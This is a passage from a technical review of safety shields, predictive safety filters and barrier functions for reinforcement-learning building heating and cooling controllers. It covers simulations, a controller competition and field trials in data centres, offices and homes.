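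A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards. Checking afterwards also works for a finished controller that wasn't designed for a shield, but it requires a way to select a replacement for an unsafe choice. The basic version uses any safe action, fixed in advance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the common practice of using a random safe action or a fixed fallback because it ignores how each choice affects later performance. In the example room, 4, 5 and 6 kW all pass the one-step check, and choosing randomly among them uses on average 1 kWh more per hour than always choosing the lowest. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the learner rank its choices so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

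### Opponents and probabilities

Treating the surroundings as an opponent gives a strong guarantee, but it can make the shield extremely cautious. If an open window doubles the example room's heat loss, holding 20 °C at −5 °C outside takes 10 kW. If the model lets the opponent open the window at any time and leave it open, no state is safe. An engineer has to rule this out by assumption, for instance that nobody leaves a window open for more than ten minutes in winter, and the guarantee then covers only households where this holds.

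A probabilistic model avoids the worst of this. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that calculates the risk of each action in each state, meaning the probability of breaking the rule if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. The sample code uses a horizon of 15 steps and sets δ to 0.05.

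The threshold applies to each decision separately. A learner can take a 5% risk now and another at the next step, because the calculation assumes safe behaviour that the shield does not enforce. If each of 24 hourly decisions carried a 5% chance of an immediate violation, the room would break its limit on about seven days in ten. To limit the risk to 5% over a whole winter, an engineer therefore needs a far lower threshold. Pranger and Könighofer regard building the model as the main remaining obstacle for users, now that software can compute the shield from the model and connect the shield to standard training programs.

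UPPAAL Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University in Denmark, combines both views. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) describes how the user supplies a model with random events. The tool first ignores the probabilities, treats the model as a game against an opponent and computes a safe strategy. It then restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that performs well within the safe one. The learner still has a choice because the safe strategy assigns a set of permitted actions to each state, as *SOS* (2019) explains. Rare events therefore restrict the permitted actions as much as common ones do, but they have little effect on which permitted action the learner prefers.

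Researchers have used Stratego for heating, though mainly for its learning step. In *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues designed a controller for six Danish apartments that share a heat pump and a 200-litre tank. The controller recomputes its strategy at regular intervals from weather forecasts and electricity prices, much as MPC does. They report energy costs 43% lower than with the building's existing control, at the same level of comfort. However, the controller trades comfort off against cost, as the weighted penalties described earlier do, so the saving doesn't show how a synthesised comfort limit would affect energy costs.

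Synthesis becomes very hard for heated buildings because temperatures vary continuously while valves and compressors switch, a combination that computer scientists call a hybrid system. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) states that obtaining an exact shield for such a system is intractable. An obvious approximation is to divide each temperature into small intervals and treat every combination as one state. A hundred intervals are plenty for the example room, but the planner that Liebeskind and colleagues tested tracked five temperatures, and a hundred intervals for each makes ten billion combinations, before counting the weather. Aalborg has produced tools for the problem. The thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022) imports such shields into Stratego, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates the synthesis of compact ones.

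### Barrier functions

Another way to describe the safe states is with a formula. A control barrier function h is positive well inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. At each step, the shield allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative at the next step, nor at any step after that. The setting α controls how quickly the plant may approach the edge. With α at 1 the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

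In the example room, a natural choice for h is T − 20, so at 20.3 °C, h is 0.3. With α at 0.5, the room must keep at least half of this margin, so it may cool only to 20.15 °C. The shield therefore raises the proposed 2 kW to 4.31 kW. It intervenes earlier than the one-step shield and less abruptly near the limit.

This guarantee requires every safe state to have an action that satisfies the condition. T − 20 meets this requirement down to −10 °C outside, the coldest weather in which the heater can hold 20 °C. In an hour at −15 °C, the room would fall from 20.15 to 19.94 °C even with the heater at full power. A valid barrier function would have to take the forecast into account, and finding one amounts to solving the backward calculation again. Engineers can often derive a formula for a small, well-understood mechanical system. For larger systems, they frequently settle for a function that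 is valid only in a small region, which makes the shield more restrictive than necessary.

Papers also use the term "barrier function" loosely. *STEMS* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) controlled batteries and heating and cooling equipment in eight simulated buildings with Texas weather. Its shield has barrier functions for battery charge, each building's power and the total load on the grid, while comfort is left to the reward. Each function checks only whether the next step stays within the limit, not how quickly the system approaches it. The shield projects any action that fails the check, which makes it a one-step projection. This may be adequate for power, which doesn't depend on earlier steps, and for a battery that can stop charging at once.

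The paper says the constraints are never violated, yet it reports a violation rate of 5.6%, compared with 35.1% under rule-based control. Both could be true because the rate includes violations of comfort limits, which the shield does not enforce. But the rate also includes violations of battery and equipment limits, so it cannot confirm that those limits held. The shield also corrects one building at a time, although the grid limit applies to all the buildings combined, and it switches to an emergency action when the projection has no solution. Without the shield, the violation rate was roughly 20%, so the shield prevented many violations.

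### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

Instead of describing all the safe states, a shield can check at each step whether a safe way forward exists from this one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. It borrows its machinery from MPC. At each step the filter searches for a sequence of N actions u₀, u₁, … that solves

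min ‖u₀ − ã‖ subject to

- each predicted state following from the last according to the constraint model,
- every action and every predicted state being within its limits, and
- the final state lying in a terminal safe set.

The terminal safe set is a set of states from which a known, simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If a plan exists that begins with the proposed action ã, the filter applies ã unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the first action of the plan whose first action is closest to ã. The rest of the plan is a backup, which the filter normally replaces at the next step. Unlike an MPC controller, the filter does not optimise energy use or comfort itself, so it leaves those choices to the learned controller.

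For the example room, the comfort band can be the terminal set as long as the outdoor temperature stays above −10 °C, because the heater can then keep the room at 20 °C or warmer. In very cold weather, a room near the top of the band may cool even at full power, but it stays inside the band. If the forecast is −5 °C now, −15 °C in the next hour and −5 °C after that, a two-hour filter finds the plan "4.60 kW, then 6 kW" and applies 4.60 kW. If the learned controller had proposed 5 kW, the filter would have accepted it.

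An hour later, the filter needs a new plan. It can always make one from the old plan by dropping the action already carried out, keeping the 6 kW, and adding an hour at 5 kW, which holds the room at 20 °C when it is −5 °C outside. A filter has recursive feasibility if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next, and therefore at every later step. If the model and the forecast are correct, finding a plan at the start is enough for the limits to hold from then on. Without the condition on the final state, the next step might have no solution, because the plan could end with the room at 20 °C just as a cold front arrives.

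If Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter cannot find a full-length plan at some step, it looks for a plan that is one step shorter. Such a plan always exists, because the rest of the old plan qualifies. The filter continues like this until the system reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over.

Another version of the filter handles imperfect models by tightening the limits by a margin that grows along the plan. It provably keeps the plant within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, if four conditions hold. The model's errors must stay below a bound at all times with that same probability. A controller must be able to steer the plant back towards its plan after a small deviation. The terminal set must be valid, and the filter must have a plan at the start. How small the errors must be depends on the plant. In the paper's own test, a simulated pendulum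 had to swing upright without overshooting, and the margin came from trial simulations. The learning controller learned the task in eight attempts without breaking a limit.

The filter's main drawback is the computation needed to solve a planning problem at every step. A robot may have only milliseconds for this, but a heating controller that acts every fifteen minutes has plenty of time, as the four-second planner in the Brussels simulation showed. A filter for a building can also look a day ahead, but it needs much the same building model and weather forecast as MPC. An engineer who has both could let MPC control the heating directly, so the learned controller has to save enough energy to justify the extra work.

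### When no action is safe

Every guarantee so far assumes that a safe action exists at the start. In the last row of the table above, with three hours at −15 °C on the way, no safe action exists. The same happens if somebody leaves a door open and the room is at 19 °C when the shield next measures it. A filter written strictly as above then has no solution and returns no action, just when the plant most needs one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even small errors in the design assumptions can cause this.

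When no plan can meet every limit, the standard fix is to add a slack variable, an amount by which the plan may go past a limit. The filter works in two stages. It first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, ignoring the learned controller's proposal. It then solves the original problem with the limits loosened by exactly that much. If a fully safe plan exists, the slack is zero and the result is the same as without it. In the example, with three cold hours ahead, even full power throughout leaves the room at 19.86 °C at the end, so the slack is 0.14 K in the last hour. The shield therefore sets the heater to 6 kW now, although the room is still well inside its temperature band.

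A simpler design puts the slack into a single objective with a penalty weight, but it can break the temperature limit even when the limit could be met. In the original one-step example, suppose the shield minimises the squared change to the proposed power (in kW) plus 10 for each kelvin below 20 °C. It then chooses 3 kW, which leaves the room at 19.89 °C, even though 3.56 kW was available and would have kept it at 20 °C. The weight has to be above about 15.6, the shadow price in these units, for the limit to hold whenever it can. Solving in two stages avoids the need to choose a weight.

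The plan that minimises the slack over the next few hours may not lead the plant back into the safe band. The 2021 paper therefore tightens the limits a little more at each later step of the plan. It also requires the final state to satisfy a barrier function, though a heavily weighted slack loosens this requirement. If no new disturbance arrives, the total slack then shrinks from step to step until it reaches zero, which the paper demonstrates in simulations of a simple linear system and a vehicle. This total is itself a barrier function, so the filter in effect computes a function that is hard to write down by hand.

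Sometimes a shield cannot work out which actions are safe, for instance because a sensor stops reporting or the solver runs out of time. A fallback controller then takes over, which in a house can be an ordinary thermostat. The Simplex architecture in aviation uses the same idea. The fallback is limited by the heating equipment. If it takes over when the room is at 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is −15 °C for the next hour, the room will be at 19.8 °C at the end of that hour. The shield therefore has to hand over while the fallback can still keep the room warm enough. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has a milder fallback, which allows the actions with the lowest risk when every action exceeds the risk threshold.

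An engineer also has to decide which limits the shield may violate. Wabersich and Zeilinger treat limits on the action as physically fixed and allow violations only of limits on the state. This suits the example room, where the heater cannot exceed 6 kW. But some equipment limits concern states, such as the temperature of the water entering a floor, and some limits on the action are not physical. Suppose a cooker is drawing 2 kW from a household supply with a 6 kW breaker. The heater could still draw 6 kW, but anything above 4 kW would trip the breaker. At 4 kW, with 20 °C inside and −5 °C outside, the room cools by 0.2 K in an hour. A shield that ranks the breaker limit above comfort allows this cooling, while one that treats both limits as equally soft may trip the breaker and leave the room with no heat.

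A shield can enforce such a ranking by solving in stages. It first minimises violations of the equipment limits, then minimises comfort violations without worsening the first result. Among the actions that remain, it picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. Equipment should usually come first, but the order can depend on how far the temperature has strayed. At 19.5 °C, a compressor that has just stopped can stay off for its minimum rest period. At 5 °C, with the pipes about to freeze, restarting early is better if the compressor physically can, because an extra start costs about a cent in wear and a burst pipe costs far more. The engineer can write this as a separate frost limit, ranked above the wear limits but below the breaker limit.

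## Does a shield help or hinder learning?

An engineer can add a shield before training starts or after the controller is finished. Adding it afterwards is simpler because the training doesn't change, but the shield then makes corrections that the controller never encountered in training. If the controller learned to let the example room cool to 19 °C, it will keep trying to do so, and the shield will keep blocking it. As Jin and colleagues point out, most shields of this kind do nothing until the controller is about to take an unsafe action, and may then force it onto a safe course that is far from the best one.

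Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this loss with a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted space, and a predictive safety filter kept it inside. A controller trained without the filter scored 222 out of 250 when it flew alone and broke the limits, but only 200 once the filter was on. A controller trained with the filter scored 214. Training without the filter but with a penalty for broken limits achieved most of that gain, scoring 210 with the filter on. During training, however, the drone broke a limit in 67% of steps with the penalty, compared with 0.2% with the filter.

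Training with the filter also took fewer steps. The fastest filtered learner passed a score of 200 in a little over half as many steps as the fastest unfiltered one, although each step took about five times as long to compute. Training with the filter therefore takes longer in a fast simulator, but it would take less time in an occupied house, where each step lasts fifteen minutes regardless of computing time. The learner saves steps because it no longer explores actions that end in failure. Pranger and Könighofer saw the same in a simulated world with patches of lava, where shielded learners earned high rewards early. The unshielded learner eventually did reasonably well but kept falling into the lava.

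### What a perfect shield costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained with a perfect shield can still reach the best result that any safe controller could achieve, even though the shield takes options away from it. A perfect shield passes every action from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely, and replaces any other action with one of these. A controller that never breaks a limit proposes only actions that this shield passes, so the learner can still find it. Anything else the learner proposes is replaced with a safe action, so it can't do better than the best safe controller.

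The proof assumes that training starts from safe states, that the plant's behaviour does not change over time and that the same shield stays on after training. It also covers only the end point of training, which an algorithm may take a very long time to reach or may never reach.

Real shields usually block some safe actions as well. The barrier function in the example room required 4.31 kW where 3.56 kW would have been enough, so a learner behind that shield can never discover the lower-power action. Oh and colleagues tested shields that only approximate the perfect one, on a simulated car with two driving tasks and five training runs per method. One shield allowed an action only if the car could still brake to a stop afterwards. There were no violations with this shield, and the final scores matched or beat those of two learners without a shield. It is harder to make a heating shield both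 safe and permissive, because a room gets cold once its heater stops, whereas a car is safe once it has stopped.

### Many proposals, one result

The one-step shield in the example room raises every proposal below 3.56 kW to that level. Proposals of 0, 2 and 3.5 kW all lead to the same heating, the same temperature an hour later and the same reward, so the learner cannot distinguish them by their results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

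It does no harm if 3.56 kW is the best action. But suppose electricity is about to become expensive and heating at 5 kW now would save money. A learner that proposes 1 kW and tries small variations, such as 0.8 or 1.2 kW, gets the same result each time, so nothing indicates that it should go higher. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each action is, and then shift the policy in the direction in which the estimate rises. An accurate critic gives every action below 3.56 kW the same estimate, so it provides no direction in which to shift the policy.

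When the learner controls several actions, it loses only part of the information. For the two rooms that share a 6 kW supply, the projection turns proposals of 4 and 4 kW, or 5 and 5, into 3 and 3. It turns 5 and 4 into 3.5 and 2.5. The learner can still find out how to divide the power between the rooms, but not whether it is asking for too much in total.

One remedy is to penalise the correction by subtracting w × (a − ã)² from the reward, where ã is the proposed action and a the one carried out. With w at 1, the learner now loses 2.4 points for proposing 2 kW and 0.3 for proposing 3 kW, so the reward reflects which proposal is closer to being allowed. Pham and colleagues penalised unsafe proposals in their robot-arm work of 2017. However, somebody again has to choose a weight. Learners explore by adding random noise to their actions, so even a learner that aims exactly at the limit is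 penalised about half the time. A large weight therefore pushes it away from the limit, which in a heated room means using more energy. In the drone simulations, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave scores between 211 and 214, and a weight of 100 gave 202.

Another remedy is to record the executed action, 3.56 kW, in the training data as if the learner had proposed it. This suits algorithms that can learn from another controller's choices, such as SAC and DDPG. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms that learn only from their own current behaviour must record the original proposal. Recording the executed action also leaves the critic with no data on proposals below 3.56 kW, so its estimates for them are guesses.

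The third remedy is to make the projection part of the policy and pass gradients through it. The gradients used to train a neural network describe how a small change in each parameter would change the result. If the projection is a quadratic program, software can calculate these gradients through it, so training accounts for the shield's correction.

### PROF in a simulated office

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of this approach for buildings. In its method, PROF ("projected feasibility"), a neural network proposes heating actions for the next three hours, and a projection moves them to the nearest plan that is allowed, according to a simple linear model of the building. As in MPC, the controller replans at every step, here every 15 minutes.

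Gradients alone do not solve the credit problem. In the example room, slightly changing a proposal below 3.56 kW does not change the executed power, so the gradient through the projection is zero. With several actions, the gradient points along the edge of the allowed set but never into its interior. PROF therefore adds to the training objective a term that grows with the squared distance between the network's proposal and its projection. This term draws the proposals back towards the allowed set, much as a penalty on corrections does.

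The test building was a simulated 600 m² space on the Carnegie Mellon campus in Pittsburgh, with water-based radiant heating. The network first learned to imitate the existing controller, which turned up the heat only when people arrived, and then trained further on three months of winter weather. From the first days, the projection made the network preheat the building before people arrived, although the examples it imitated included no preheating. On some very cold mornings the room was still too cold, because three hours of full heating were not enough.

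PROF used 4% less heat than the better of two earlier learned controllers and 10% less than the other. The 4% saving came with a cooler room, because the better earlier controller targeted the middle of the comfort band, while PROF settled at the band's lower edge.

A further comparison isolates the effect of the gradients. With the same starting network and the same projection but no further training, heat use was 14% higher than with PROF. With training that ignored the projection, it was 8% higher. So the network still learned when training ignored the shield, but it learned more when training took the shield into account. These are averages over five runs, and the spread between runs was about 6%, so the 8% difference is encouraging but not firm.

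Markgraf and colleagues later compared this arrangement with a simpler one, in which the learner treats the shield as part of the building. They prove that the best achievable result is the same for both. For one family of algorithms, which choose actions at random from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of each state, even the individual training updates are the same. For algorithms with a deterministic policy, the simpler arrangement worked better in three of four simulated tasks, including one that traded indoor temperature against electricity cost. Passing gradients through the shield caused several training runs to fail. Adding an extra penalty for corrections let this method match or beat the simpler arrangement, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. So a shield in the simulator with a modest penalty on corrections looks like the sensible starting point for most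 heating controllers.

### The Smart Buildings Challenge

A contest provides the most direct comparison of shielded and penalised learning in buildings. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) ask entrants for a single controller that can run commercial buildings that are new to it. Entrants get six simulated buildings, each with recorded weather from five places. The organisers then score the controller on six other buildings in five other climates, for 30 days at five-minute steps. The score is the weighted sum of comfort, energy cost and carbon mentioned earlier. The simulator enforces some ventilation limits, such as keeping every damper at least 10% open, so nobody can save energy by shutting off the air. It does not enforce comfort, which only affects the score. Entries close on 15 January 2027, and trials in real buildings are to follow.

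Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues found that their planner did equally well in these buildings with a firm comfort band and with a penalty above the shadow price. They also tested both versions on 48 new buildings. There, the penalty weight that had worked best on the training buildings scored 3.9% worse than the firm band, mostly because of a few buildings where comfort was more expensive to maintain. The difference was 11.6% in Phoenix, and there was none in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. A weight ten times larger did as well as the firm band everywhere, but no better than it.

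The penalty does work better when comfort is worth less than it costs to provide. When the researchers rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006 instead of 0.6, the best penalised planner beat the firm one by 28%.

At the contest's own weights, then, a firm limit and a sufficient penalty have practically the same best solution, so any difference between learners trained in these two ways must come from the learning. Chen and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in three separate versions, using the contest's fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier or a projection. All three learners received the same information from the building model, but only the one with the projection had its actions corrected. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths (lower is better) on four building and climate combinations held back from training, with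 the part due to discomfort in brackets.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

At the first evaluation, the projected learner's comfort loss was about 1/150 of the other two learners'. It could work on energy and carbon from the start, while about half of the others' early improvement came from learning to keep rooms in the band. The Lagrangian learner had caught up by 1.2 million steps and was clearly ahead by 3 million. By then, the projected learner was performing worse than it had been at 150,000 steps. Its comfort had hardly changed, but its energy and carbon cost had risen by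 more than 40% since 1.2 million steps.

The figures up to 400,000 steps are averages of three runs, and the later figures are averages of only two. Both projected runs got worse, ending at 56 and 58, while the Lagrangian runs ended at 21 and 35, so the reversal is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues have not identified the cause of the decline. They rule out overfitting to the training buildings, because the cost rose there too, and excessive exploration, because the policy was becoming less random. The decline also set in gradually, some time after they had restarted the optimiser. The only candidate they name is the credit problem, in which PPO credits its own proposal for the result of a different action. This would fit the steady comfort and rising cost. Many combinations of airflow and heat keep a room in its band, and the projection selects the one nearest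 to the proposal, however expensive it is. If the proposals drift, the rooms stay comfortable but the cost rises. The experiment didn't test whether the usual remedies, a penalty on corrections or gradients through the projection, would have prevented the decline.

None of the learners came close to the best possible result. On the contest's hidden buildings, the planner with the firm limit scored 0.0119, while the Lagrangian learner scored 0.0354 after 1.2 million steps and the projected learner 0.0499. Proofs about the eventual result of training are of limited help when training stops this far from the best result.

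At five minutes each, 400,000 steps take almost four years in a real building, and 3 million take more than 28. A controller that learns in an occupied building would therefore spend its whole useful life in the period before the reversal, when the projection was ahead. In a simulator, 3 million steps take about half a day, so an engineer could train with a multiplier and add the shield at the end. Chen and colleagues did not test that combination, and the drone results suggest that the controller would lose some performance when the shield is added.

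### Taking the shield away

A learner that trains behind a shield can come to rely on the shield for safety. In the example room, as long as the lowest allowed power is also the best, a learner that proposes 0 kW all winter gets the same result as one that has learned the right power for every hour. If the shield is then switched off when it is −5 °C outside, the room with the first learner cools from 20 °C to 13 °C in eight hours.

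Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained it in four ways and tried each policy in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
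| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot trained with only a shield did worse without it than the robot that had never had one. Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals removed most of this dependence. But the penalty alone did almost as well as the penalty and shield together, so training with the shield contributed little to the good result without one. It contributed more when random disturbances affected the robot's movement, with 91.7% success for the two together against 87.6% for the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both methods, and it avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs with no shield running. But removing the shield in the simulated task raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

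The drone controllers showed the same dependence. With a weight of 1 on corrections, the score fell from 214 to 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the shield. With a weight of 10, the score without the shield averaged 211, but the drone still broke its limits, so a high score without the shield is not evidence that the controller has learned them.

Work from 2026 mostly accepts the policy's dependence on its shield or tries to reduce it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to cooperate with their filter by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, and treats it as critical that the same filter stays in use after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training the policy on the task and training it towards the actions as corrected by projection, so that it needs fewer corrections. It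 also points out that the safety guarantee applies to the corrected actions, not to the policy itself.

None of these removal tests involved a building, but the mechanism does not depend on the system being controlled. A heating engineer who trains a controller behind a shield should count how often the shield corrects it, because comfort figures can be good even when the controller relies on those corrections. If the shield fails in service, the fallback controller has to take over, even if the learned controller still works.

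## What have field trials in real buildings shown?

Learned controllers have run real heating and cooling systems under enforced limits for months at a time, and most of them saved energy. The enforcement's contribution is harder to judge, because researchers nearly always kept it on throughout. To measure it, they would have to run the same learned controller in the same building with and without the shield, and few building managers would welcome the unshielded run.

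Field trials are rare. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found 2,892 papers on the two methods in buildings, about 4% of which reported tests in real buildings. Of the 104 field papers they reviewed, 14 used reinforcement learning, three of them in homes. Mulayim and colleagues add a fourth home trial, from 2025, and report that learned controllers had been tested in homes for a total of 43 days before their own trial.

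Most of the learned controllers in the review handled comfort and equipment limits through penalties in the reward. In over 70% of all the tests, the new controller set only targets, such as a room or water temperature, and left the valves and compressors to the existing controls. So a typical trial had some protection beneath the learned controller, but it came from the manufacturer's controls rather than a shield.

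### Checking a cooling plant's instructions

The best-known early deployment is at Google, where engineers first built a program that recommended data-centre cooling settings for operators to apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software dropped settings whose predictions were too uncertain and checked the best of the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time.

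The local check also guards against software faults in the cloud that a single check there might miss. Google also limited the learned controller to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao don't report figures for violations or how often either check rejected an instruction, so their account is useful for understanding the design but doesn't show how well it worked.

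Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the limits in much more detail. One plant served several university buildings, the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Fifty-nine limits applied to actions, such as the range of water temperatures the controller could request. The software could enforce these exactly by comparing each candidate action with the permitted values. Another 24 limits applied to later measurements, such as the highest temperature in a pipe over the next 15 minutes, so enforcing them required a prediction.

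Ten neural networks made the predictions, and an action passed if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and u the limit. Luo and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the limit is 7.2 °C and the predictions average 7.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum is 7.3 °C, so the software discards the action. The margin is therefore wider where the networks disagree. But this constraint model is itself learned, so only the checks on the 59 action limits amount to a shield in the strict sense.

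The learned part had a serious fault at first. The old rule-based controller had hardly varied many of its settings, so networks trained on its records could predict the measurements quite well without using the settings. Such a network can't screen actions, because it predicts the same result for all of them. The predictions of ten such networks may also be close together, which makes the margin small when the predictions are least reliable.

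The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what they expected from physics and past data. The average prediction error had not revealed it. They reduced the problem by choosing the inputs more carefully and training only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

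The networks also predicted only the next 15 minutes, but some limits applied over longer periods. For example, a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. The engineers therefore used hand-written rules instead of the learned controller to set the number of running chillers.

Writing down the limits was slow because the plant managers had never had to state them so exactly. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the plant went back to its old rules. The new limits also forbade some sensible actions that the old rules were taking, and the engineers relaxed those limits. Over the trial, the learned controller met the measured limits about as often as the old rules did. Luo and colleagues did not run it without the filter, explaining that the trials were too short to test the system's parts separately.

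### A comparison with the safety measures off

Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual Safety Policies for Energy Savings*, made the missing comparison in a five-storey commercial building of about 9,000 m² with the heating on. Their program learned in the building itself, setting the hot-water temperature, pump speed and valve positions every 12 minutes.

It had two safety measures. One was a penalty in the reward when a room missed its set temperature. The other was a second neural network, a classifier, which predicted whether an action would leave any room too cold. If the classifier rejected an action, the software took the one with the highest estimated value among those the classifier accepted. If it accepted none, the heating ran at full power. The classifier works like a shield that checks actions after the controller has chosen them, except that it has to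 learn what is safe from its own mistakes.

Indoor temperatures missed the requirement 34.6% of the time without the classifier and the penalty, and 9.6% of the time with them. The system also used 9% less power with both in place. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because Lin and colleagues changed both measures at once. Without the penalty, the reward counted only energy, so it gave the controller no reason to meet the temperature requirement. A fairer test would have kept the penalty and switched off only the classifier. One building also cannot run both versions at the same time, so differences in the weather or in the stage of training may account for part of the result.

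The classifier's accuracy stayed above 90%, but that is weak evidence that it works well. If about one action in ten leads to a cold room, a classifier that calls every action safe is right 90% of the time. The share of unsafe actions it catches matters more. More encouragingly, the daily share of actions it replaced fell from 14% at the start to about 9.5%. The policy was apparently learning to need fewer corrections, as it should under the penalty.

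Most of the remaining cold spells came just after the heating started in the morning. It came on at 7:00 and the building opened at 7:30, so after a cold night there may have been no way to warm the rooms in time. Fixing this requires letting the heating start earlier, which a safety measure that acts only from 7:00 cannot do.

### Limits on a thermostat and a fallback

In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues used about the simplest shield possible. The software never sent the thermostat a target below 17 °C, whatever the learned controller or the planner proposed. This rule needs no model of the house, because the thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating itself. It would therefore have kept working however wrong the learner's own model became. That model did drift, and by the end of the month its value for the heat gained from sunshine was negative, which would mean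 that sunshine cooled the house.

Setting a minimum target temperature does not guarantee that the room stays at or above it, though. The example room's 6 kW heater can hold 17 °C only when it is −13 °C or warmer outside. In a long spell of colder weather, the room would fall below 17 °C even with the heater at full power.

The floor also did little for comfort. The occupants wanted 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night, so a controller could keep the house up to three degrees too cold in the daytime without reaching the floor. They reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first was on the second day, when the house got cold before the controller had adjusted, and the other two were when both the target and the measured temperature were 18 °C.

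Mulayim and colleagues also estimated the share of people who would be dissatisfied at the recorded temperatures, assuming the same clothing and activity throughout. It was 7.3% under ordinary control, 9.9% under the planner and 13.5% under the learner. The customary limit is 10%. The researchers did not run either controller without the floor, but the complaints came at temperatures the floor allowed or failed to prevent, so it can have done little more than protect against extreme cold.

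In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) gave their controller more direct access to the equipment. It set the valve of a water-cooled ceiling in a 23 m² Swiss office every five minutes during the summer of 2023. They trained it in a simulator based on a heat balance much like the example room's, with a second store of heat for the ceiling. They had fitted this model to two weeks of measurements, and its typical error on later data was 0.6 °C.

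The comfort band of 22–24 °C appeared only in the reward, so no shield checked the learned controller's actions. A fallback controller took over if the learned one failed or lost its connection. To stay in control, the remote computer had to send a signal that changed every 30 seconds. This is sensible because a crashed computer cannot be relied on to report the crash.

After adjusting for the weather, Silvestri and colleagues found 69% less temperature violation with their first learned controller than with a rule-based one. So a penalty can work well in a real room when the simulator matches the room reasonably closely. On three hot days in August, the room still rose about half a degree above the band towards evening, with the valve almost fully open. A shield could not have opened the valve much further, but one that looked far enough ahead might have cooled the room more in the morning.

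The fallback was needed often, because the connection failed for more than two and a half hours on several days. The learned controller in Indiana also stopped five times because of faults in outside software or the measuring system, losing about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of controllers in a commercial building where failures also often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms. This evidence suggests that buildings use the fallback for missing messages more than any other part of their safety equipment.

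Lost messages can also mislead a shield. Suppose the example room is at 20 °C, with −5 °C outside, and the shield approves 5 kW to hold it there. If the instruction never reaches the heater and it stays off, the room will be at 19 °C an hour later, even though the shield's calculation was correct. A learner that trains on data from that hour will also wrongly learn that the room cools with 5 kW of heating. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for training, and the same check would be useful for a shield.

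### How far to trust the savings

The trials differ a good deal in what they compared the learned controller with:

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | about 9 months, several data centres | performance before the trial | 12% at first, later about 30% |
| Luo and colleagues | 3 months at each of two plants | rule-based control on alternate days | 9% and 13% |
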